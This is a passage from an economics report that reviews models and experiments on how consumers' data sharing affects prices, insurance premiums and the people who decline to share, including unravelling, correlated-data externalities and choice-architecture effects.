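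Rhodes and Zhou note that sharers and people who refuse would not affect each other if sharers could not buy at the list price. Their "privacy-choice externality" is the harm each new sharer does by pushing up the list price for people who refuse and for sharers who get no discount. People ignore this harm when deciding whether to share, so too many do. In one example with two competing firms, 91% share, but consumers as a group would do best, and be about 9% better off, if 46.5% did.

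Competition between firms does not reliably protect customers. A monopolist gives a discount only to a sharer who values the product at less than the list price, and it charges her that full value, so she gains nothing by sharing. If customers mind the loss of privacy, nobody shares. When two firms compete, their discounts leave sharers better off, so everyone may share, and the list price may then rise until it no longer limits what anyone is charged. If customers' values run from $0 to $100 and the product costs more than $62.50 to make, customers can end up worse off with two firms than with one. Better data security can also leave customers worse off by making them more willing to share.

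Whether data sharing raises or lowers prices depends on how firms use the data. If a platform recommends the product that suits each sharer best, she has less reason to shop around, and sellers raise their prices for everybody. If it recommends the product with the best value after subtracting the price, sellers have to cut prices to be recommended. In an example of the second case, with two sellers and values from $0 to $100, the price is about $48 if nobody shares and $41 if everyone does. A person who refuses in this example benefits from other people's sharing, and a law that let everybody withhold their data would leave them all worse off, because nobody would share.

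### Insurance with and without a cross-subsidy

The software firm profits when people who refuse pay more. In theory, competing insurers do not, but refusing can still become expensive because people who share their data stop paying part of other customers' claims. *Transparency Aversion and Insurance Market Equilibria* (Gemmo, Browne and Gründl, 2017) shows when refusing becomes expensive in this way.

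In one insurance model, insurers cannot tell careful customers from risky ones, so they sell a policy with full cover and a cheaper one with a deductible that only careful customers choose. If there are many risky customers, each policy breaks even. If there are few, insurers do better by charging them slightly less than their cover costs. The lower price keeps risky customers on full cover even if the other policy's deductible is reduced, and careful customers will pay a little extra for that reduction. The extra payment covers the loss on risky customers, which makes it a cross-subsidy.

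Insurers then add a monitored policy with full cover, priced at each customer's own expected claims. Careful customers choose it unless they dislike monitoring too much, and risky customers never do. For simplicity, each careful customer in the model either doesn't mind monitoring at all or minds it enough to refuse.

In their numerical example, which can be put in thousands of dollars, everyone has $10,000 and may lose $9,000. The chance of a loss is 70% for risky customers and 40% for careful ones, and one customer in five is risky. Solving the model with these figures gives the following policies:

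| | Risky customers | Careful customers who refuse | Careful customers who share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | $4,590, full cover | $3,350, deductible $1,690 | – |
| 30% of careful customers share | $4,890, full cover | $3,190, deductible $2,290 | $3,600, full cover |
| 85% of careful customers share | $6,300, full cover | $1,020, deductible $6,450 | $3,600, full cover |

When 30% share their data, the subsidy shrinks because fewer careful customers remain to fund it. When 85% share, the subsidy ends, and risky customers pay premiums that cover their full expected claims. The careful customers who refuse pay lower premiums, but they are worse off because they now bear most of any loss themselves.

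Gemmo and colleagues measure these changes by the logarithm of wealth, so a change of 0.01 is worth roughly 1% of a person's wealth. Sharers gain 0.079 in both cases. Careful customers who refuse lose 0.022 when 30% share and 0.089 when 85% do. Gemmo and colleagues also report that total utility rises slightly in both cases, but this seems to be an arithmetical error. They put the losses for risky customers at 0.017 and 0.114, while their model implies 0.057 and 0.380, apparently because they counted only the outcome without an accident, which has a 30% chance. With the corrected losses, total utility falls in both cases. The error does not affect their general result, because they prove only that total utility can rise or fall.

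*A Theory of the Effects of Privacy* (Bonatti, Huang and Villas-Boas, 2025) gives the example of a gene that causes illness. If insurers can see who carries it, premiums become more unequal, and total welfare can fall even though insurers gain nothing. This is because people who don't yet know their own risk would rather pay an average premium for sure than risk a high one for the chance of a low one. But the model assumes that nobody can prove their own risk, so it leaves out the pressure to volunteer that information.

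Monitoring makes no one worse off if there was no cross-subsidy before it. In the same example, there is no cross-subsidy once more than about 58% of customers are risky. People who refuse keep the same policies, while sharers exchange a large deductible for full cover at a fair price. The revised version, *Privacy Concerns in Insurance Markets* (Gemmo, Browne and Gründl, 2018), adds that a dislike of monitoring hurts careful customers most in this case, because refusing means giving up a lot of cover.

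An older model, in Filipova (2006), *Endogenous Information and Privacy in Automobile Insurance Markets*, gives drivers more control over their records. A device records everything, but drivers review the data at home and decide how much to send, roughly as customers of Progressive's TripSense programme could choose whether to upload theirs. Careful drivers always have clean records, but a risky driver may have some clean stretches, so if careful drivers send 60% of their records, 40% of risky drivers can pass as careful. The insurer treats anyone who sends nothing as risky.

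If there was no cross-subsidy before, both groups gain on average. Careful drivers get more cover, and risky drivers get a chance at a subsidised policy, while those who don't get one pay what they paid before. If there was a cross-subsidy, risky drivers are worse off on average, as in the model of Gemmo and colleagues. Filipova's result for risky drivers depends on them being able to hide the bad parts of their driving record, which an insurer could prevent by requiring the whole record.

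### When disclosure makes firms compete

Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They begin with a single seller, as Strausz does, and customers who can either prove exactly what they would pay or stay silent. In this case they agree with Strausz that disclosure never helps customers. In the software example, people who stay silent always face a price of at least $50.

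The result changes if customers can prove that their value for the software falls within a range. Suppose a trusted intermediary can certify that a customer's value is between $50 and $100, between $25 and $50, between $12.50 and $25, and so on. The firm earns the most by charging the bottom of each range. Customers who value the software at more than $50 still pay $50, and a customer who values it at $40, and so would not have bought it before, pays $25. The firm takes in $3,333 instead of $2,500, and the customers' total gain rises from $1,250 to $1,667. Nobody is worse off, since people who cannot prove anything can still pay $50, as before.

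These ranges are stable because nobody in them gains by revealing more. A customer who values the product at $30 pays $25, and she would pay $30 if she proved her exact value. In competitive insurance, the lowest-risk drivers in any range would gain by revealing more, so the range would unravel. Partial disclosure therefore protects people much better from a seller who wants to know what they can pay than from an insurer who wants to know what they will cost.

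With two sellers, all-or-nothing disclosure can be enough to lower every shopper's price. In a simple model, two shops at opposite ends of a street sell the same product, which costs them nothing to supply. Shoppers live evenly along the street, and walking its whole length costs $20 in time and trouble. Without disclosure, each shop charges $20. With disclosure, each shopper decides separately whether to tell each shop where she lives. Someone who lives near the east shop tells only the west shop, which offers her a price of zero because it needs a very low price to win her. The east shop correctly guesses that a silent shopper lives nearby, but it also knows about her other offer, so it charges $10. People in the middle of the street tell both shops and pay less than $10.

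A shopper who withholds her data from the east shop still pays half of what she used to, even though the shop draws an unfavourable conclusion from her silence, because its rival has her data. In Rhodes and Zhou's model, she has to make one choice for all firms, so she cannot share her data with one firm to get a lower price from another.

This optimism calls for caution because these are the best outcomes that Ali and colleagues construct, and their models allow others. For example, a single seller can learn every customer's exact value, so customers need some way to coordinate on the ranges. The street example also requires a shopper to know which shop to tell, and to be sure that neither will pass her data on to the other.

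### What an observer should expect to see

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the number of sellers, whether people can share only part of their data or share it with only some firms, and whether sharers can also buy at the price offered to people who refuse.

| Market | Terms for people who refuse, as more people share | Model |
|---|---|---|
| One seller, and opting out takes effort | Price rises towards the maximum | Anderson and colleagues |
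| Sharers can also buy at the list price | Price rises | Rhodes and Zhou |
| Insurance with a cross-subsidy | Risky customers pay more; careful ones pay less for much less cover | Gemmo and colleagues |
| Insurance without a cross-subsidy | No change | Gemmo and colleagues |
| People don't yet know their tastes, and sharers cannot buy at the uniform price | No change | Anderson and colleagues |
| Sellers compete to be recommended on value after price | Price falls | Rhodes and Zhou |
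| Rival sellers, and people choose which of them sees their data | Price falls compared with no disclosure | Ali and colleagues |

Claims help show why an insurer has raised its prices. If it raised them because safe drivers left the unmonitored group, average claims in that group should rise by about as much as premiums. If premiums rise but claims don't, the insurer is more likely to be pushing people towards monitoring or exploiting customers who don't shop around. An observer also has to compare deductibles and cover, because careful customers in the Gemmo model are worse off even though their premiums fall.

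*Privacy for Sale* (Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp, 2026) proposes a test for a firm that sells both a cheaper version with data sharing and a more expensive private one. If the customers who most want the product also mind data use most, selling both versions leaves no customer worse off than a ban on data sales would if, and only if, the private version costs no more than the product would under the ban. This price comparison is another form of the absolute penalty. If those customers instead mind data use least, no customer is worse off with both versions on sale than under a ban.

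The prices people pay may not show the worst offers firms make to people who refuse. In Strausz's model everyone consents, so nobody pays the $1,000, and sales records would show willing customers and no penalty. An observer could find the penalty only by asking the firm for a quote while refusing to share data.

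## Models in which one person's data reveals another's

An insurer can use other people's driving data to set a quote for a driver who refuses monitoring. She has to give her age, address, car and yearly mileage to get any quote, and the insurer can apply to her what it has learned from monitored drivers with the same traits. Its prediction would be the same if it had never offered her monitoring.

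### How much other people's records reveal

The accuracy of such a prediction depends on how alike the drivers are and how many of them share. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for it. Suppose the insurer expects drivers in one district to cost $1,000 a year each, and its guess for any one of them is within $200 of the truth about two times in three. Its uncertainty is the average squared error of that guess. Half of the uncertainty comes from things the drivers have in common, such as dangerous local junctions, and half from personal habits, so the correlation between any two drivers' risks is 0.5. Because a driving record is a noisy guide, one record alone removes only half of the uncertainty about its owner.

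The table shows what the insurer learns about one driver who has shared nothing, if her neighbours' records suggest costs of $1,150 on average.

| Neighbours who share | Uncertainty about her removed | Her predicted cost | Margin of error | Further uncertainty her own record would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $1,000 | $200 | 50 points |
| 1 | 12.5% | $1,038 | $187 | 41 points |
| 10 | 38% | $1,115 | $157 | 23 points |
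| 100 | 49% | $1,146 | $143 | 17 points |

Even a million neighbours' records would narrow the margin only to $141, because they contain no information about the half of her risk that is personal. The prediction can also move in her favour. If a hundred neighbours' records had pointed to a cost of $850, the insurer would expect her to cost $854. Insurers already have years of claims from each district, so in practice the neighbours' records add only information that those claims lack.

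### Why data sells for too little

The last column of the table can explain why people accept so little for their data. Suppose a driver would want $100 to let the insurer know everything about her. If nobody else shares, her record reveals half of that, so she asks for $50. Once a hundred neighbours have shared, her record would remove only 17 points of uncertainty, so she accepts $17. She cares about privacy as much as before, but refusing now protects less of it. This is another possible explanation of the privacy paradox, which Strausz attributed to firms making refusal unattractive.

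The fall in price can lead people into sales that leave every seller worse off. Suppose a platform would pay $100 to know everything about a user, and two users, whose data have a correlation of 0.9, each value keeping all their information private at $200. One user's record alone is worth $90.50 to the platform, $50 for what it reveals about its owner and $40.50 for what it reveals about the other user. Its owner wants $100 for it, so there is no sale. But if each user expects the other to sell, each expects to lose privacy worth $81 anyway, and selling her own record would cost her only another $44. Both therefore accept $44. The platform pays $89 for information worth $125 to it, and each user ends up $81 worse off than if neither had sold.

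At a price of $44, two users would both refuse if each expected the other to refuse. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets whichever outcome it prefers, an assumption that favours their result.

In their model, the market works well in two cases. If data about different people are unrelated, each person's choice affects only herself. If everyone values privacy at less than the data are worth to the platform, everyone should share, and the externality only keeps payments low. The market fails when some people value their privacy more than the data are worth to the platform and their data are related to other people's. People who hardly care about privacy then expose someone who cares about it a great deal. People who would each have refused on their own, like the two users above, are also exposed.

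Even a weak correlation between people's data can make the market harmful. In one of their examples, ten people value privacy at 90% of what the data are worth, and another ten value it at five times what the data are worth. A correlation of about 0.06 between the groups is enough for the market to do more harm than good, even counting the platform's gain as a benefit. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can add another, because some users move to the platform where fewer people like them share data, and everyone loses the benefit of being in one place.

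### When the buyer of the data sets prices

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people dislike others having information about them. In *The Economics of Social Data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) instead derive the harm from prices. In their model, an intermediary buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices.

Suppose a hundred consumers each buy one more unit of a product for every dollar the price falls. The amount they would pay for the first unit varies with a standard deviation of $10, half of the variance is common to all of them, and each knows her own tastes. If the intermediary sells the data without names, the producer learns the overall level of demand. It then charges more when demand is high and less when it is low, which costs each consumer about $18.94 on average, while the intermediary pays each of them 37.5 cents.

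Consumers accept because each would lose $18.56 even if she refused. The producer can estimate her demand from the other ninety-nine consumers' data, so her own data add little value. The producer pays $1,262.50 for the data, and the consumers together receive $37.50 of it. With ten consumers instead of a hundred, they would still receive $37.50 in total, but the producer would pay only $137.50. Bergemann and colleagues prove that as the number of people grows, the payment to each person generally falls towards zero while the intermediary's profit keeps growing. An intermediary worried that everyone might refuse together could approach people one at a time and pay the early ones more, which would cost it little per person in a large market.

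Removing names does not protect the person who refuses to sell her data, because the producer can only predict her from other people's data and sets her the same price either way. If the intermediary sold named records, the producer could set a price for each consumer and would pay $2,500 for the data. But each consumer would then give up information that nobody else's data reveal, and would want about $19 for it. The intermediary's profit would fall from $1,225 to about $606, so it prefers to leave the names out, which spares people who sell their data from personal prices.

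Other people's data can also help consumers. They may not know how much they would value a new technology, or how well a therapy would work for them, and they can learn from other people's experience. If they have a lot to learn, they can gain more from better choices than they lose when the producer uses the data to set prices. But this sharing may not happen, because the intermediary profits from named data only if other people's data explain at least a third as much about a consumer as everyone's data combined, including her own. Where people's tastes are unrelated, the intermediary cannot make money even when sharing would benefit everyone.

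### Hiding among the people who refuse

*Data Privacy and Algorithmic Inequality* (Liu, Sockin and Xiong, 2023) shows how other people's choices can weaken the protection that a right to opt out gives to those with most to lose. In its model, a platform passes data to sellers of ordinary products and to sellers of "temptation goods", products such as gambling that harm the buyer but that some people struggle to resist. Strong-willed people share their data because they get more useful advertisements and can ignore the rest. Weak-willed people get the same benefit from sharing but also attract sellers who know their weakness, so the most strongly tempted opt out.

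How well people who decline to share data are protected depends on who else declines. Suppose a quarter of people are weak-willed and each of them is drawn to one of three temptation goods. If nobody shares data, an advertisement for one of these goods shown to a random person has a one in twelve chance of reaching someone drawn to it. Once the strong-willed and the mildly tempted have shared, everyone left is weak-willed, and the chance rises to one in three. Liu and colleagues call the protection that the others had provided "camouflage".

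In this case, as under unravelling, the seller learns something from a refusal. But under unravelling a careful driver can share her record to avoid being grouped with riskier drivers, while a compulsive gambler who shares hers shows sellers how to tempt her.

Liu and colleagues fitted the model to American online spending in 2021 and found three possible outcomes, depending only on what weak-willed people expect each other to do:

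| Weak-willed people who share | Average gain per weak-willed person | Average gain per strong-willed person |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $349 | $1,691 |
| 60% | $78 | $1,691 |
| All | –$187 | $1,691 |

In the 40% case, no seller finds it worthwhile to advertise to the people who refuse to share, so they avoid ads for temptation goods but also miss products they would have liked. In the 60% case, the refusers are so strongly tempted that sellers of temptation goods advertise to them even without data. If all weak-willed people share, total welfare is 16.6% higher than in the 40% case, but only because the total includes the firms' profits.

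These figures are rough. They assume that temptation goods take 42% of what weak-willed people spend online, a number taken from a shopping site's survey about going over budget. The model also assumes that people know their own weaknesses. Those who don't would have no reason to opt out, so a real opt-out right probably protects fewer vulnerable people than the model predicts.

### When one customer's record changes another's price

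In these models, the people whose data causes the harm have chosen to share it with a platform. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) looks at a firm that already has a customer's data and decides what to pass on. For example, a retailer knows whether a shopper pays for quality, which an insurer would like to know. Suppose the insurer's policy is worth $300 to some people and $100 to others, and costs nothing to supply. The insurer charges $300 if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that a customer values the policy at $300, and $100 otherwise.

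Suppose a woman has never used the retailer, and the insurer puts her chance at 31% and charges her $100. If the retailer reveals that someone similar to her pays for quality, the insurer raises its estimate to 37.5% and charges her $300. In Sun's example this happens one time in four, and it cuts her expected gain from buying insurance from $62.50 to $43.75. Other people gain, because the retailer's message can also lower the insurer's estimate for them to one in three, so they are charged $100. Among those harmed, people whose estimates rise just above one in three lose the most, because they were the most likely to buy at $100 and refuse at $300.

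Sun then lets the retailer sell its data for a share of the insurer's extra profit. The retailer's disclosure stays the same until that share reaches a threshold, and then the retailer reveals everything. The threshold is one half if there are twelve people like this woman for every customer whose record the retailer holds. If there are fewer than four, the retailer would not reveal everything even for all of the insurer's extra profit. Past the threshold, the woman's expected gain falls to $25.

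Limiting the data that the retailer may pass on would protect her, but it would also take away the lower prices that other people get. Sun finds that a consent right does better than either such a limit or no rule at all. The right lets each customer forbid the insurer to use another person's record in setting that customer's price, so customers allow the use only when they gain from it. Ordinary consent, by contrast, belongs only to the person the record describes. Sun's right works only if the insurer can be made to price a customer as though it had never seen the record.

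Sun also finds that the harm disappears under perfect competition, where sellers charge what a product costs them regardless of what they believe about the buyer. This is less reassuring for car insurance, because insurers have to predict what each driver will cost them. In the district with the dangerous junctions, competing insurers would all raise the decliner's premium towards $1,146.

### Sharing, refusing and consent

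When disclosure unravels, a careful driver can still protect herself by sharing her record and paying a premium that reflects her own risk. When drivers' data are correlated, how much sharing helps her depends on how much of her risk is personal. At a correlation of 0.5, her own record still removes 17 percentage points of uncertainty after a hundred neighbours have shared, so a careful driver in a bad district could gain by sharing. At 0.9, the neighbours' records remove 89% of the uncertainty and hers removes about one more percentage point, so she can do little to correct the insurer's estimate by sharing or to keep her risk private by refusing.

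Unravelling raises the price for decliners as a group, whereas predictions from other people's data raise it for some decliners and lower it for others.

Under both unravelling and correlated data, the sharers' consent can be valid, but it does not cover the person harmed by their sharing. Under unravelling, she has usually at least received the same offer, but under correlated data she may never have dealt with the firm that collected the records, and so had no chance to refuse.

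Unlike inference from silence, prediction assumes that decliners resemble sharers with the same visible traits, and it fails when they do not. In the report's opening example of sixty drivers, all twenty sharers were careful and cost $800 each. A model fitted to their records would predict $800 for everyone, but the forty decliners cost $1,100 on average. Records from more drivers like those twenty would make the insurer more confident in the wrong figure. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform knows how people's data are related, or at least how likely each possible relation is, and they call learning this from past data a challenging question. This is especially hard to learn about decliners, because a firm can measure how sharers resemble each other but has no records from decliners to compare.

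An insurer would discover the mistake when the decliners filed claims. It could then add $300 to the premium of anyone who refuses to share data, but that would again be inference from silence. Other people's records are therefore most useful for predicting risks that have little to do with the decision to share, such as dangerous junctions, and least useful for predicting the habits that make people refuse.

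## Laboratory and survey experiments on disclosure

Insurers have no driving records for people who refuse monitoring, so they cannot check directly whether refusal is a sign of bad driving. In laboratory games, experimenters assign the good and bad records themselves, so they can see which participants hide them.

### Workers who can prove their health

*Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2015) reports an experiment with such a game, set in a small labour market. Benndorf's doctoral thesis, *Privacy and Economics*, gives the full design. The experimenters recruited 204 people in Berlin and put them in groups of six. In each of fifteen rounds, a computer gave every member of a group a different health score, which represented the value of her work to an employer. For 100 points she could buy a certificate that proved her score,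 and the computer then paid her that score. Workers without a certificate each received the average score of all the uncertified workers in their group. Everyone could see the six scores but not who held which. Participants received one euro for every 500 points.

The workers' scores came from three lists. In one, one worker scored 600 and the rest scored 300 or less, so in theory only she should buy a certificate. In another, one worker scored 200 and the other five scored between 448 and 607, and those five should buy. In the last, the scores rose in even steps from 200 to 600, and the top three should buy. Across the three lists, half of the workers should in theory have bought a certificate, and 41% did.

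Most of the mistakes were failures to buy a certificate. Workers who should have bought one failed to do so 21% of the time, while workers who had no reason to buy one bought one anyway 4% of the time. The table shows the list on which theory predicts the most unravelling.

| Score | How many higher scorers must buy before it pays her to buy | Bought, neutral wording | Bought, health wording |
|---|---|---|---|
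| 607 | 0 | 96% | 85% |
| 582 | 1 | 91% | 81% |
| 551 | 2 | 78% | 65% |
| 510 | 3 | 71% | 44% |
| 448 | 4 | 35% | 32% |
| 200 | It never pays | 0% | 10% |

The worker with 607 points keeps 507 after paying for the certificate, which is more than the average of 483 she would get if nobody bought one. The worker with 582 would keep 482, one point less than that average, so she should buy only if she expects the top worker to buy. The worker with 448 should buy only if she expects all four workers above her to buy. Benndorf and colleagues think many players reason only a step or two ahead, which would explain why so few low scorers disclosed and why hardly anyone disclosed without a reason, since hiding takes a single step of reasoning.

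However, a worker with 448 points could reason correctly and still hide her score, because some of the workers above her also hid theirs, even in the neutral version. If the workers' choices were independent, she would have earned about 365 points on average by hiding and 348 by buying. Unravelling can therefore stall because people correctly expect others not to disclose.

Benndorf considers two further explanations. One is that players make random mistakes, and make them more often when a mistake costs them little. This predicts well how often workers hide, but it also predicts that one in five workers with 300 points on the first list would buy a certificate by mistake, and only 7% did. The other is fairness. When the worker with 600 points buys a certificate, her pay rises from 300 to 500 and everyone else's falls from 300 to 240, and some people might not want to do that to their group.

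The last column of the table comes from a version with different instructions. The neutral instructions mentioned only a number and a yes-or-no choice, while the others described the score as a state of health and the purchase as a health certificate. The payoffs were identical, and nobody's real health was involved. Among workers who should have bought a certificate, the share who did not rose from 21% with the neutral instructions to 34% with the health wording, so reminding people of something private was enough to slow the unravelling.

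Choices moved closer to the theory with practice, and in the neutral version more than 90% matched it towards the end. Some of the groups with the health wording also learned after each round what everybody else had chosen, but this made no measurable difference.

### When people judge the silence

The shortfall in the Berlin game came entirely from the workers, because a computer paid silent workers the exact average. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used people in both roles. Senders held private information and chose whether to give it to a receiver. They disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The experimenters also asked senders and receivers what they expected of each other. The senders' expectations were accurate on average, and those who withheld more did so because they expected receivers to be lenient. Many receivers,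 however, were not suspicious enough of withheld information, at least when they did not get repeated feedback.

Benndorf then ran a second version of the labour market, with 108 participants and human employers. Two employers bid for each worker at the same time, and the one whose bid she accepted earned the value of her work minus the wage. The certificate cost either 100 points or 1 point. In theory, half of the workers should buy it at the higher cost and 83% at the lower one, but 34% and 65% did.

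These employers paid workers without a certificate roughly what such workers were worth on average, making a profit of about 7 points per hire. But they underpaid workers with certificates by about 68 points, or 13%, so a certificate priced at one point effectively cost a worker about 69. At that cost, theory no longer predicts that five of the six workers on the first list buy a certificate, and is consistent with only the top two buying. In the experiment, all of the workers worth 600 points bought one, as did 89% of those worth 300, 61% of those worth 260, and 22% or fewer of the others.

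Benndorf suggests a reason for the difference. When both employers know exactly what a worker is worth, neither gains by bidding her full value, so both bid low. When she is silent, their guesses differ and she takes the higher bid, which raises her wage. In insurance, a driver with a proven cost of $800 could similarly pay more than $800 if only a few firms competed for her. Careful drivers would then gain less from sharing, and fewer of them would share.

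Receivers did worse in a 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, which Benndorf discusses. Sellers could reveal the quality of their goods for free to four bidders. With practice, the sellers ended up disclosing almost everything, but a later analysis found that bidders overpaid for goods whose quality sellers did not reveal. Benndorf thinks the larger number of bidders may explain this, because the most optimistic of four guesses is likely to be further off than the more optimistic of two. His own result comes from only three sessions for each certificate price, so it does not show that people in general interpret silence correctly. The finding about feedback matters more for insurers, because they get that feedback from claims every year.

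With human employers, every worker at the top of a list bought a certificate, compared with 82% in the comparison group from Berlin. Benndorf attributes this to fairness, because a worker who faces employers does not lower other workers' pay by disclosing. But his comparison group had the health wording, while the game with employers was worded only in terms of productivity. Under the neutral wording in Berlin, 89% to 98% of top workers bought a certificate, depending on the list, so the wording could account for most of the gap.

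### Dislike of sharing and the wish to hide

People in these games could refuse for reasons unrelated to their scores, as the health wording showed. Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, separates two motives. An intrinsic preference is a dislike of sharing data regardless of what the firm does with it. An instrumental preference is the wish to avoid what the firm would do after seeing the data, such as raising a premium.

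The balance between the two motives determines what a refusal reveals. In the opening example of sixty drivers, thirty cost an insurer $800 a year and thirty cost $1,200. Suppose the insurer pays everyone $50 for joining, takes $20 off the premium for a good record and adds $20 for a bad one. Careful drivers then gain $70 by sharing, and risky drivers gain $30. Suppose careful drivers also tend to be more private, so that half of them would need more than $70 to share, while only a fifth of the risky drivers would need more than $30. Fifteen careful drivers and six risky ones then decline. They cost $914 on average, compared with $1,000 for the whole group, so refusal in this example is a sign of good driving.

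Now the insurer raises the adjustment from $20 to $200. Careful drivers gain $250 by sharing, and perhaps three of them still refuse. Risky drivers would lose $150 by sharing, and all thirty refuse. The drivers who refuse now cost the insurer $1,164 on average, so refusal has become a sign of bad driving, although nobody's driving or feelings about privacy have changed.

To measure the two motives, Lin needed to know the information people chose not to share. Participants from an American online panel first filled in a survey about smartwatches, their plans to buy digital devices, and their income, age, children and other personal details. Afterward they learned that a smartwatch maker wanted their answers, and they ticked a box for each answer they were willing to share. Because the survey came first, Lin also had the answers people withheld, except for questions they had skipped. The analysis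 covers 2,583 people.

Each answer participants shared added one percentage point to their chance of winning a gift card worth $33 on average, or about 33 cents per answer. For some participants, the reward was the same whatever their answers said. Any reluctance to share in this group was intrinsic, because the company was fictitious and nobody expected to deal with it again. For others, the reward was higher if their answers showed a high income or a plan to buy a device, and lower otherwise.

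The intrinsic cost of sharing was small on average but varied a great deal. Without payment, 50% of participants shared their gender and 29% shared information about their children, compared with 70% and 53% when they were paid. Lin estimates that the average participant would want $0.14 to share their gender, $1.87 for their income and $2.37 for details about their children. A firm would have to pay $10.34 on average for a full set of demographic answers, and $29.72 to persuade 97.5% of people to give them.

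Plans to buy a device followed the standard theory. When the reward depended on the answers, people who meant to buy were more willing to share, and the shared data showed somewhat stronger buying plans than the full data, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Income did not follow the theory, because the people who shared were not noticeably richer than the rest, even though richer participants gained more by sharing. Lin's explanation is that richer people also dislike revealing their income more, which offset their larger gain from sharing. In Lin's simulations, a firm that assumed everyone who withheld their income was poor would greatly overestimate how many poor customers it had.

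That explanation has weaker support than the result. Lin reports that richer participants in the fixed-reward group shared less, but the correlations were weak, and a later passage describes the people who most disliked sharing as less wealthy. If the later passage is right, something else must have kept richer participants from sharing.

Lin also simulated how a firm could use refusals to share data as evidence when setting smartwatch prices. With full data on everybody, the most profitable prices averaged $199. A firm that used only the answers people had shared would charge $179 on average, and one that also took account of who had refused would charge $194. Using refusals therefore helped the firm correct its average price, at customers' expense. But it barely raised profits, because the people who refused differed widely and the firm could not tell from a refusal which of them would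 pay more.

Other people refuse even when offered good money. In another experiment in Benndorf's thesis, participants could sell their contact details to a large telecommunications company, which would use them for marketing and not pass them on. About five in six sold for as little as €5, but about one in six refused, and some of them turned down as much as €50. If one driver in six refused monitoring on principle, and the others did not mind sharing, decliners in the earlier example of drivers who cost from $200 to $1,800 would pay about $1,336 instead of $1,800. But participants in the experiment gave up at most €50, while some of those drivers would give up hundreds of dollars a year, so the principled minority would probably shrink as the penalty grew.

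### Defaults and anchors

Lin's figures also show why firms do not simply buy consent. In the smartwatch simulation, the missing answers were worth about 27 cents each to the firm if it bought them from all its customers, far less than most people wanted for their more sensitive answers. A firm in that position can try to lower the price people ask.

Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, tested how the way a choice is presented affects the price people put on their data. They asked 5,028 Facebook users how much money they would accept for five kinds of data, such as their posts, likes and lists of friends, using a method that rewards honest answers. Participants said which prices on a list they would accept and could then type in their own. The experimenters randomly varied the default, which was to share, not to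 share, or no default at all. They also randomly varied the anchor, a number that people see first and that pulls their own answer towards it, by using a price list that ran from either $0 to $50 or $50 to $100.

People asked for 14% to 22% less for their data when sharing was the default than when they had to opt in, and 37% to 53% less when they saw the low price list instead of the high one. The percentages vary with how very high answers are treated. With every answer capped at $100, making sharing the default lowered the price people asked by about $5, and showing the low list lowered it by about $16. The average price was about $64 for each kind of data, but this figure depends heavily on the lists, because answers clustered at the ends of the list people saw.

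The low anchor reduced the price most people would accept, but it also put some people off. The share who named an extremely high price or said they would not sell at any price rose from 15.5% with the high list to 21.2% with the low one.

Defaults and anchors also change who declines. People who asked for less money were generally younger, poorer and less educated, and people with these traits also responded more strongly to the design. A firm using the design that brings in the most data therefore tends to collect even more from groups who would have sold cheaply anyway. Lin and Strulov-Shlain calculate that switching to the least distorting design would reduce the bias in the data by 46.5% on average and its volume by only 7.7%.

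These effects would be large if they applied to the drivers who cost from $200 to $1,800. With a privacy cost of $400, half of the drivers share and decliners pay $1,400. If a default cut the privacy cost by 22%, to $312, 61% would share and decliners would pay $1,488. If a low anchor cut it by 37%, to $252, about 69% would share and decliners would pay $1,548. Decliners would pay more in both cases even though nothing about the drivers or the insurer's costs had changed. It is unknown whether design changes people's privacy costs as much for driving data as for Facebook data. A default can also lower only the privacy cost that people act on when they choose, so those it persuades to share would be worse off than they expected if they still mind being watched afterwards.

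### Known and uncertain risks

Participants in Lin's experiment knew how the firm would use their answers, because the request explained it in plain language, and their beliefs about the reward for sharing were about right on average. Customers of AI services usually know much less. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with 610 people on an online platform.

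Participants first gave personal data, either demographic details or measures of preferences such as their attitude to risk. They then chose between a standard basket of products and one that an AI system had tailored to them. The tailored basket paid more, but choosing it risked leaking their data to a pricing algorithm. The algorithm later offered each participant a share of 100 coins to accept or refuse. It offered half if her data had not leaked and less if it had.

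A leak can deter people because it costs them money or because they dislike the leak itself. To tell these apart, the experimenters gave a comparison group a lottery with the same odds and the same loss, but no leak. Everybody handed over their data whichever basket they chose, so the experiment measures dislike of a leak, not dislike of sharing.

When participants knew that the chance of the loss was 30%, about half chose the tailored basket, whether they faced a leak or a lottery. The known risk may still have deterred some people, but the leak deterred no more of them than a lottery with the same possible loss. When participants knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, those who faced a leak chose the tailored basket significantly less often than those who faced a lottery. This held for both the demographic details and the anonymous preference data, though the effect seemed stronger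 for the demographic details.

Erlei and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about leaks deters people from using personalised AI more than a dislike of leaks as such. Earlier evidence is mixed. They cite a study by Acquisti and Grossklags in which people put a lower value on their data when they did not know who would receive it, and another in which people preferred not to know the odds of a privacy violation that would cost them money. The setting probably matters, and participants in Erlei and colleagues' experiment had just heard that a leak would make the seller's offer worse.

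Participants could also bid for a label showing whether a new AI system would leak their data. On average, they bid more than the label was worth to them in coins. This contrasts with the small sums people often accept for their data and fits the idea that they dislike not knowing.

Some customers refuse to share data because the terms are vague. Like people who refuse on principle, they make it harder to tell who is refusing because they have something to hide. If a firm explained its terms clearly, many of these customers would agree to share, but those who still refused would look more suspicious.

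### From the laboratory to the market

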